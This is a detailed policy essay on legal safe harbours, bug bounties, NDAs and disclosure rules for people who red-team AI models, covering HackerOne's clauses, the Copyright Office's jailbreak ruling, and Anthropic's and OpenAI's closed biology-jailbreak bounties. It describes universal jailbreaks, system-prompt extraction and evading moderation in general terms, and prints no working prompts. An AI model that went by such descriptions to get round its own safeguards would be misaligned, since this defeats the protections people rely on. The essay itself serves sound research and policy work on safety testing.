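HackerOne introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a clause for companies to adopt, in the same year. A company that adopts the clause authorises good-faith security research and promises not to take legal action over that research. HackerOne defines the research almost exactly as the Justice Department does and turns the clause on by default for new programmes.

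The phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" is a problem for AI testers. A chatbot that shows a user a stranger's conversation plainly has a security flaw, but one that explains how to make a poison, or favours job applicants of one race, may not have one in the usual sense. To benefit from the definition, a tester would have to argue that harmful output is a security matter, a position most companies reject in their bounty rules. HackerOne asked the department how its policy applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, was still waiting for an answer in January 2026, when she said that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

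For federal crime, the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Under the same policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify charges. The department wants prosecutors to focus on people who had no authorisation, or who knowingly entered a part of a system that was closed to them, such as other users' emails. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account fits neither description. A tester who deliberately opens other people's conversations to prove a leak may fit the second, so their protection depends much more on the definition of research.

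Testers still face other legal risks. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, points out that the policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that state anti-hacking laws still apply and that some are broader than the CFAA. The department can also change the policy without asking Congress, and the 2022 version replaced one from 2014.

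### Protection from lawsuits and protection from suspension

Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company had a bug bounty, a safe harbour and a researcher access programme, and how it enforced its usage rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

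The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI widened its own after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper. As of March 2024, it also covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the limits were still unclear. The word "academic", for example, leaves it unclear whether hobbyists and journalists are protected.

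The paper proposes that companies offer two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. In the researchers' model wording, the company treats good-faith testing as authorised under the CFAA, brings no claim for bypassing protections, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. A technical safe harbour protects the tester's account. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, gives them a way to appeal, and restores any account it suspended by mistake. It also agrees not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

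In exchange for legal protection, testers agree to test only the systems that the company has opened to testing. If they come across private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must also keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The technical safe harbour is harder to provide, because a tester and a criminal may type the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting someone outside the company tell them apart. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own account keys, so that the developer could trace any misuse to that organisation. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but let independent reviewers examine suspensions afterwards, under published criteria.

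Advance approval would suit a professor better than a self-taught finder without an institution, who would have to rely on the appeal. It would also do little good if companies chose only friendly partners, a danger the researchers acknowledge. They describe a strong impression among testers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programmes. OpenAI was still selecting its own outside testers in January 2026. CyberScoop reports that the company commissions their work at its discretion, and that some work as little as five to ten hours a year.

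More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

The number of people deterred by the lack of protection is uncertain. The paper's account of "chilling effects" comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which they acknowledge leave out people whom the risk had put off entirely. The account could therefore understate the problem, or overstate it because the participants were campaigning for a remedy. One sign of an effect is that researchers did much of their testing on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account that a company could close. That helps the researchers but may leave more widely used products less thoroughly tested.

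Most of the reprisals described in the paper are account suspensions. The closest it comes to a lawsuit over AI testing is OpenAI's allegation that the *New York Times* had hacked its model, which OpenAI made while defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit. If suspensions are more common than legal action, the technical safe harbour would help more people than the legal one, but companies and platforms have mostly worked on the legal one.

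### The request for a copyright exemption

The Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years and advises the Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision. Good-faith security research already had an exemption when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, backed the petition and asked the Office to extend it to other harmful output. A group of academics, including Longpre, joined them. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

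Copyright owners, an app developers' association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the proposal. They feared that a broad exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. They also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

The U.S. Copyright Office largely agreed with that last argument. Its reasons, given in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), depend on whether the law applies to AI testing at all. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she examined the three barriers that the supporters had named and found that Section 1201 was not what hindered the research.

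An account's password system is a textbook access control, and someone who hacked one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban and logging in with valid login details. Most federal district courts had held that using valid login details without permission is not circumvention.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, did not count as access controls either, because they only require the user to hold off on sending more requests. OpenAI's own documentation explains one of the supposed ways around them, which is to wait longer after each error message.

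The most important safeguards were the filters and safety training that jailbreaks defeat. Unlike a password, a refusal comes from a program that the person is already using. The Register found that filters and safety training do not control access in the legal sense, because an almost infinite variety of prompts gets past them. She also saw no evidence that a system processes jailbreak prompts differently from other prompts. Companies justify excluding jailbreaks from bounties by complaining that they are endless, but here that argument helped the testers.

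Another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text. It thought that a tester who used a jailbreak to extract them would be circumventing a protection. NTIA supported the exemption. If the exemption was refused, it wanted the Office to read the existing one for security research as covering some AI testing, arguing that biased or discriminatory output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption.

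The evidence of harm was thin. One jailbreak study had cut back its tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to suspended accounts. Southen had lost accounts at Midjourney but finished the project. Neither case showed that fear of Section 1201 had stopped anyone, and the Office pointed to several studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard that had gone ahead without apparent trouble. It also quoted Longpre and colleagues' own observation that a legal safe harbour does not prevent suspensions. The Register thought an unnecessary exemption could even do damage by implying that jailbreaks outside it were illegal.

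The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the outcome as good news, because a federal office had stated in writing that jailbreak prompts and new accounts do not by themselves violate the section. That seems right, and the office's reasoning may help most testers more than the exemption would have. But the decision did not restore anyone's account, and it is only one office's interpretation of a limited record. NTIA's disagreement shows that a judge could rule differently,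 at least on the system-prompt case.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions for the new round were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview of the round mentions only repair by subject, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments in February 2027 and replies in March. The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research looks safe.

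### HackerOne's AI clause of January 2026

With no statement from the Justice Department and no exemption from the Librarian, HackerOne wrote a promise that companies could make themselves. HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January, for use alongside its 2022 clause. The text is short, and much of its effect comes from small changes to the older wording.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The 2022 definition refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability". Dropping "security" and adding "unintended outcome" extends the definition to problems such as a poison recipe or a biased ranking of job applicants. The word "potential" should also protect a tester whose suspicion turns out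 to be wrong, or whose finding the company later dismisses as expected behaviour. The new definition omits the word "solely", which appears in the 2022 version, so a tester who also hopes to publish a paper or earn a bounty has less to worry about.

The other conditions resemble those of 2022. Testers must design the work to avoid harm to individuals and the public, and must use the results mainly to promote the safety of the AI system or its users. The second condition omits people who never use the system, even though they may be the most likely victims of a dangerous jailbreak. Research to protect them probably qualifies as promoting the safety of the system itself, but the drafters could have said so explicitly.

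One of the three promises a company makes by adopting the text is to exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with it. This addresses the contract problem that the Copyright Office had identified as the real obstacle. A company that has waived its rule against jailbreaks has a weaker excuse for banning a tester, but the clause is not a technical safe harbour because it does not require the company to turn off automatic enforcement, hear an appeal or restore the account.

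The company also promises not to take legal action against the tester or report them, including for bypassing technical protections. Its declaration that the research is authorised may protect the tester more than a promise not to sue would alone. The CFAA applies to access without authorisation, so the owner's permission should help the tester defend against criminal charges as well as a lawsuit from the company.

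Finally, if someone else takes legal action against the tester, the company will make it known that the tester acted in good faith, provided the tester asks and the company has the information. That could be useful evidence, but the company doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer or cover damages.

The exclusions are examples of conduct that "may be inconsistent" with good faith: withholding findings until someone pays, damaging systems unnecessarily or taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. Because the copying example is limited to competing products, it leaves room for a tester who shows that someone could steal a model but has no plan to sell one.

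The clause applies to research that testers report to the company while its programme is active, so it does little for someone who publishes without reporting or whose report arrives after the programme has closed. Adopting the clause also does not widen what the programme accepts, so a company could promise not to sue people who test for jailbreaks and still decline to read their reports.

It is hard to establish which companies have adopted the AI clause. HackerOne's launch statement doesn't identify any; it names Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others only as customers of the platform. Adopters get a badge on their programme page. Uptake is likely to be lower than for the 2022 clause, because companies have to opt in to the AI clause, while the 2022 one is on by default for new programmes. Once a company has switched the AI clause on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off.

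### Who judges good faith

Anthropic's clause is an example of the main alternative. In its public bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against people who "in our sole determination" make a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. The same phrase appears in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025. The company says it will generally presume good faith if testers follow its rules, which include avoiding harm, doing no more than is needed to prove a vulnerability exists, and leaving other people's data alone.

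The bounty text does not mention HackerOne's AI clause. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic has adopted it, because a company does so through a setting on the platform and need not rewrite its policy. The two texts, and the 2024 proposal, differ in these ways:

| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's AI clause | Anthropic's bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover tests for harmful output? | Yes | Yes | Jailbreaks are out of scope |
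| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | The clause names no judge | Anthropic alone |
| Does the company waive its terms of service? | Yes, for the research | Yes, to a limited extent | No stated waiver |
| What happens to a suspended account? | Appeal, and reinstatement after a mistake | No promise | No promise |
| Does the company help if others sue? | It confirms good faith | It confirms good faith on request | No promise |

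Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate address, but its promise not to sue covers research into "vulnerabilities" under a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope. The written promise is therefore weakest for jailbreak testing, the kind that most clearly breaks the company's usage rules. It would be strange for Anthropic to sue someone over a report it invited, and there is no sign that it has done so.

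The policy also requires testers to comply with all applicable laws. Testers want a safe harbour because they cannot be sure how the CFAA or a state law applies to them. A company can remove some of that doubt by declaring the testing authorised, but making legality a condition leaves the doubt with the tester. Testers must also keep a vulnerability secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose it, and the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to reply. A tester who waited 90 days, heard nothing and published would break the policy. One provision favours testers by keeping each disclosure under the version of the policy in force when they made it, even if Anthropic later changes the policy.

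There are good arguments for letting the company decide who counts as a good-faith tester. Anyone caught extracting weapons instructions can claim to be a researcher, and the company holds the account history that might show otherwise. Dishonest people can work around a detailed definition. The company must also protect its other customers, and it pays for the computing that testers use. The Copyright Office, which has no product to defend, raised the same worries about abuse and cost when it considered research on other people's servers.

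One objection is that a promise of legal protection is worth little if the company can decide, after reading an embarrassing report, that it never applied. HackerOne argues that companies should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. It wants the company and the tester to agree, and to turn to established practice if they cannot. It also opposes removing protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. These principles appear in its guidance for companies, but the clause that a company adopts contains no procedure for disputes, so a court would presumably have to apply the definition of good faith.

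Longpre and colleagues would protect testers who could justify in court afterwards what they had done. Criminals who broke the rules could not protect themselves by calling their work research. The company could still sue over real misuse, but it could no longer decide for itself whether a tester deserved protection.

The critics have the better argument about lawsuits. A company gives up little by accepting an outside standard for them, because it never needs to sue within the hour and a judge will look at the evidence before anything happens to the tester. But staff deciding whether to suspend an account may have only minutes to act if they see someone apparently collecting instructions for a weapon, so they cannot wait for an independent panel. It makes sense to let the company suspend the account first, so long as someone else can review the decision soon afterwards. Anthropic's clause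 keeps the company's discretion over lawsuits, even though the company needs it less there than for suspensions. HackerOne's clause doesn't provide for a review of suspensions, which is the review testers need most.

### What a company cannot promise

Even the most generous clause binds only the company that adopts it, so prosecutors can still bring charges. The owner's authorisation should matter under the CFAA, but no company can make it lawful to produce material that the criminal law forbids outright, such as sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues accept that their legal safe harbour would protect testers only from civil claims, and they ask governments to add protection from criminal charges through statutes or policy statements like the one issued in 2022.

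One company's permission does not bind other companies either. Suppose a bank adopts HackerOne's text and runs its chatbot on OpenAI's model. A tester who jailbreaks the chatbot has the bank's permission, but OpenAI has not waived its own terms. During the copyright proceedings, HackerOne raised the reverse problem, that a model's developer may welcome testing when the businesses that run copies of the model have not agreed to it. A tester who wants to try one jailbreak on five companies' products needs permission from all five.

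A company also cannot waive the rights of the people whose data it holds. If a tester opens a stranger's conversation to prove a leak, the company can confirm that it authorised the test, but the stranger never agreed to it. HackerOne suggests to companies that authorisation may help to show that such access was not a "data breach" that privacy law requires them to report. This gives companies a reason to adopt the clause, but it might also mean that the stranger is not told about the access, even if they would want to know.

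### The state AI bills of 2025 and 2026

State legislatures could have filled some of these gaps when writing new rules for AI developers, but they have not, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). This August review, by a project that promotes safe harbours, covers ten bills in seven states, counting companion versions once. Four had become law, one each in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish safety frameworks and report incidents. None creates an offence or liability for researchers, and none gives them a safe harbour.

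The review mostly covers people who use AI models to test other systems, such as a security consultant who asks a model to sort the results of a network scan. It raises the concern that developers will refuse such requests more often. A Michigan bill and one of the Illinois bills, which has not passed, list a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the dangers that developers must plan for, without distinguishing an attacker from a consultant working under a signed contract. California's law and several similar measures cover models that act without meaningful human oversight. They exclude work directed by a person but could include an automated scanner that a client has approved.

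All these measures set high thresholds. California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test causes. Disclose.io concedes this but argues, in what it labels an inference, that developers will respond to the measures by restricting any ability that could in theory lead to such harm. The inference is plausible but difficult to test, because developers were already refusing many requests about hacking before the bills were drafted.

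Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access that is "without authorization" or exceeds the authorisation granted, and that damages data or a system. An authorised test is therefore not one of the dangers the developer must plan for. The developer may still refuse a tester's request or close the tester's account.

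## Closed bounties and secrecy agreements for dangerous prompts: 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI run closed bounties that give selected testers explicit permission to attack their safeguards. The bounties pay for universal jailbreaks that make a model answer dangerous questions about biology. Testers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they find. Critics of these agreements accept that nobody should post a working prompt of this kind on social media before a fix. The dispute is over what else testers must keep secret, from whom, and whether the duty should ever end.

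### Why a universal jailbreak is dangerous to share

Someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions, so a universal jailbreak would help them more than one that works for a single question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. They add that jailbroken models may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons, though this doesn't mean that any have done so.

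Publishing a prompt before the company has fixed the vulnerability lets anyone use it while it still works. Even after a fix, which is rarely complete, attackers can use the prompt as a starting point. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, which the first company's fix does not protect.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and the people who run them can leave out any safety classifier. A prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards will therefore keep working on those copies.

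A leaked jailbreak does the most damage when it was hard to find but is easy to copy. Secrecy protects less when the jailbreak was easy to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques to find between tens and hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A patient attacker could do the same without seeing a leaked prompt. Someone who holds a model's weights can often train out its safeguards and may not need a prompt at all.

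### How the closed bounties work

Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. The programme gave participants access to safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only bounty for safety problems in released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output.

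OpenAI took longer. When it opened its security bounty in 2023, it asked people to send model safety issues through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It announced a biology bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, in July 2025. The two companies' programmes developed as follows:

| Start | System under test | What the jailbreak must do | Top reward |
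|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's unreleased safeguards | Get answers to a set number of harmful questions | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Work across many topics related to weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Answer ten questions on biology and chemistry with one prompt | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
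| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Answer five questions on biology with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models | Defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| Present terms | Anthropic's latest, most advanced model | Give detailed answers to a set of biological questions | $35,000 |

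**Vetting.** Applicants to OpenAI's first programme gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, according to the company's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). OpenAI also invited the trusted biology testers on its own list. For the 2026 programme, it asks applicants only for their name, affiliation and experience. In 2025, Anthropic looked for experienced testers or people with demonstrated expertise in jailbreaks. It now reviews applications as they arrive. Neither company explains in its announcements how it checks what applicants write about themselves.

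Participants in Anthropic's bounty test the safety classifiers described in its paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. These classifiers screen both requests and answers, and are trained on artificially generated examples. A written list of principles defines what they should allow and block. Under the present terms, participants get free access to a special version of the model with the same classifiers as the live product. They may use it only for authorised testing, so they should not risk losing a personal account. OpenAI requires applicants to have an existing ChatGPT account and moves those it accepts to a separate platform.

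OpenAI's participants must start from a clean chat, so they cannot use earlier messages to make the model more compliant. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the attack must not trigger moderation, so a prompt can fail even if the model answers. One prompt must also answer every question, which is demanding. If a prompt had an 80% chance of getting each answer, independently, it would complete a set of ten questions about 11% of the time and a set of five about 33% of the time. The five questions in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) may therefore have been an easier target than the earlier ten. But they may also have been harder or better defended, and outsiders cannot check because both sets are secret.

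In both 2025 programmes, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. The GPT-5.5 programme dropped the smaller prize. Its testing was to run from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the programme would become permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI tells participants about later changes of scope, so the public announcement names no model newer than GPT-5.6.

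The higher reward is still less than a third of what an exceptional finding in OpenAI's ordinary security bounty could earn, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Bounty prices depend partly on what a finder could get elsewhere and what the company would lose, and most victims of a biological attack would not be OpenAI's customers.

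Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on an internal rubric for the detail and accuracy of the extracted answers. It decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak revealed enough harmful information to count. OpenAI's rule that a jailbreak must get every question answered is simpler, but OpenAI does not publish what it accepts as a successful answer. It awards smaller sums for partial success at its discretion.

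The bounties now cover fewer subjects and pay more. Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its current terms, the company seeks information about biological threats. OpenAI dropped chemistry from its questions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A jailbreak that yields only instructions for a chemical weapon would now fit neither programme.

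### What participants may not reveal

Anthropic lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without express permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, other participants' identities, or "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)". A final clause covers all other information related to the programme and, read literally, stops participants from telling anyone what they earned, how long Anthropic took to act, or that it rejected their finding.

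This agreement differs from an embargo, which ends, because it covers vulnerabilities that have been fixed, "even resolved ones" in its wording. Participants must ask Anthropic for permission to disclose a vulnerability however long ago the company fixed it, and the terms give no grounds on which Anthropic must agree.

From July 2025 to April 2026, each OpenAI announcement included the sentence "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Completions are the model's answers. Because the NDA covers communications, a participant who disagrees with OpenAI's verdict cannot publish the correspondence. In the July 2026 announcement, OpenAI says only that accepted applicants will sign an NDA. None of these announcements includes an end date or an exception, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the restriction as indefinite.

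Participants agree that Anthropic may indefinitely use, store, share or publish the data they submit for safety research, model development and related purposes. Anthropic can therefore write a paper about a jailbreak that the person who found it is not allowed to mention. The same term allows Anthropic to warn another developer, but the terms do not require it to.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic has explained why it limits the number of participants more fully than why it requires secrecy. It said in 2024 that starting with invited testers would let it refine its processes and give timely, constructive feedback, and that it planned to open the initiative more broadly later. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) again gave timely feedback as the reason for keeping the programme invitation-only. The terms say that the NDA protects the programme's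 confidentiality, which restates the rule without justifying it. OpenAI's announcements give no reason.

There are some good reasons for secrecy agreements. Participants see a list of questions whose answers the company considers dangerous. Anyone who obtained the list could also write a prompt that got the model to answer those questions and few others, which would ruin the test. Participants learn how the safeguards work, and the successful ones leave with a working attack and the hazardous text it produced. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that disclosing a vulnerability before it is fixed could lead to serious harm.

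Another reason for secrecy in 2024 and early 2025 was that participants were attacking safeguards Anthropic had not released, and companies routinely keep unreleased products secret. This reason is weaker now that participants mostly test a copy of the live system, though Anthropic still runs occasional trials of future classifiers.

The companies also have to compete with illicit buyers. Anthropic said its 2025 safeguards included contractors who watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and a bounty with "substantial rewards". Paying a finder achieves little if the finder can then sell the same prompt to someone else, so any sensible bounty would restrict resale. A ban on sharing the prompt would be enough to do this, without also forbidding the finder to say, a year after the fix, that a universal jailbreak had existed.

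### The objections to permanent secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the NDAs depart from the terms of coordinated disclosure, the older norm under which a finder stayed silent for a few months but could still tell other affected parties in private. They trace the change to ordinary software bounties, where legal scholars have documented a spread of NDAs. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", with no guarantee of payment.

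Her question applies most strongly to someone who has already found a fault and only wants to report it. A participant in a closed bounty gets permission to test and a chance of a large reward in return for signing. Anthropic also provides free access to the model. But participants sign before they start, so the agreement binds even those who spend weeks testing and earn nothing.

The terms may also deter capable testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One user was interested in the work but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." These comments don't show how many good testers the terms deter. The companies could compare applications under different terms, but they have published no such figures.

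A permanent NDA also removes the pressure of publication, which Arora and colleagues found speeds up software patches. Anthropic and OpenAI have other reasons to fix a biological jailbreak quickly, including fear of a disaster and of how governments would respond. The public cannot tell how well these reasons motivate the companies, because participants may not reveal how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak.

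#### Warning other developers and governments

A universal jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on models from four others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant may report it to those companies. Anthropic's wording seems to forbid this without consent, because other developers are outside the programme. The case is harder if a tester discovered a technique on another company's model before joining, because the terms do not specify whether submitting it to Anthropic brings the tester's earlier knowledge under the NDA.

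A participant who believed that a company was ignoring a serious danger would also need that company's permission to tell the government, unless the law overrode the contract. This is the hardest part of the agreements to defend, because a government's biosecurity staff can keep a prompt secret. Anthropic has accepted looser terms in its 2026 channel for cyberattack jailbreaks, which requires no NDA and leaves finders free to tell other affected companies.

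#### Grading in private

The companies decide how serious a jailbreak is, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the companies have a motive to understate it. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and finds that the developers listen but dispute severity, set their own repair timetables and do not guarantee that they will act.

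That is evidence of disagreement, which may be honest. The essay gives no example of a company unfairly marking down a bounty submission, but the NDAs would make such an example hard to publish, so its absence is weak evidence about whether this happens.

Anthropic has a plausible reason for keeping parts of its rubric private. A rubric that scores the accuracy of answers about dangerous biology presumably must contain or imply the correct answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal mostly avoids this problem. They want each developer to publish enough for an expert in the field to judge whether a submission is high-severity, which would not require publishing the correct answers. They also want decisions to be open to appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the developer would publish how often it did so.

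They would narrow the NDAs along similar lines. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the fault or a set period had passed. Finders could also notify governments and submit the same jailbreak to other affected developers. In the long run, the two want an independent clearing house to receive reports and manage the embargo.

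The essay also calls for bounties that run all year and cover many kinds of harm. By the time it appeared on 3 August, both companies had year-round bounties for biology. But both have narrowed the range of harms they cover by dropping chemistry from their sets of questions.

### Whether an outsider can report without signing

Two Anthropic reporting channels are exceptions to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak involving weapons. One is an email address for safety reports, which the company was already advertising in August 2024. The other is a public web form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which invites people to submit universal jailbreaks they have found that draw out information about biological threats. The form mentions no application, vetting or NDA.

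The form seems to have grown out of a narrower request that Anthropic made in May 2025 for reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms such as social media. The form's current wording would also include jailbreaks that the reporter invented. Someone with a chemical-weapon jailbreak would have to use the email address, because the form covers only biological threats.

The critics have a stronger case if the emphasis is on "safely". On the page for the form, Anthropic does not promise a reply, a reward, a date for a fix or protection for the reporter's account. Its written promise not to sue applies to research under a policy that excludes jailbreaks. Ordinary email is also a poor way to send hazardous text, though a finder could describe the problem first and ask how to send the rest. A careful person can therefore get the report to Anthropic but has little idea what will happen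 next.

OpenAI comes closer to the critics' description. In its July 2026 announcement, it directs people who want to help outside the biology programme to the Safety Bug Bounty and the Security Bug Bounty, neither of which is meant for jailbreaks. In 2023 OpenAI had a separate, general form for safety reports, but the announcement does not mention it. A finder in a hurry might reasonably conclude that joining the closed programme was the only way to report a jailbreak.

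### Transluce's 60-day limit

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a different set of rules three weeks after the essay. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), dated 27 August, governs what its own staff do when they find a fault, so it shows what a finder considers reasonable when it writes the terms itself.

The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must give malicious people meaningful help and allow them to cause concrete harm in the near term. It must also have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, along with a small number of other severe safeguard failures, such as those involving biological weapons or cyberattacks.

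Universal jailbreaks don't easily meet the requirement for a specific fix, so Transluce presumably counts a partial fix as enough. Otherwise it would have to treat the most dangerous jailbreaks as behavioural flaws, for which it promises developers no advance notice.

When Transluce finds a security vulnerability, it generally tells the developer first. If the system is already public, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, but it will extend this period by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The 60-day limit is shorter than the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues suggested in their 2024 safe-harbour proposal. If Transluce reasonably believes that the fault may affect other systems, it may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them, which participants in the closed bounties may not be free to do.

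Behavioural flaws include sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, hate speech and most other weaknesses in safeguards. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, an attacker gains little from knowing that a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, but a customer who knows could choose another product, so an embargo would mainly protect the maker's sales.

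Transluce may withhold details from publication if they would mainly benefit malicious people, such as information that enables someone to make a biological or chemical weapon. It is especially willing to do this for models with published weights and other systems that cannot feasibly be fixed. It may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

Transluce may also hold back some of the attack strings, the exact texts that defeated the safeguards, to test the developer's fix. Suppose it has 50 and gives the developer 30. If the developer's new classifier blocks all 30 but misses most of the other 20, the classifier has learned the examples without fixing the underlying weakness. This check is a good answer to the fear that a deadline will produce a rushed classifier that recognises little beyond the reported wording.

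Transluce's policy has two exceptions. First, Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect testers, but users of an uncooperative company's product could learn of a vulnerability at the same time as attackers. Second, a contract can override the policy. When a developer grants privileged access under an NDA, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its rules as far as the contract allows. For example, a Transluce researcher who joined Anthropic's closed bounty could not use the 60-day limit to escape the bounty's terms.

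#### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. The requirement is that evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during their evaluations. Transluce does not say that the 60-day limit comes from the standard.

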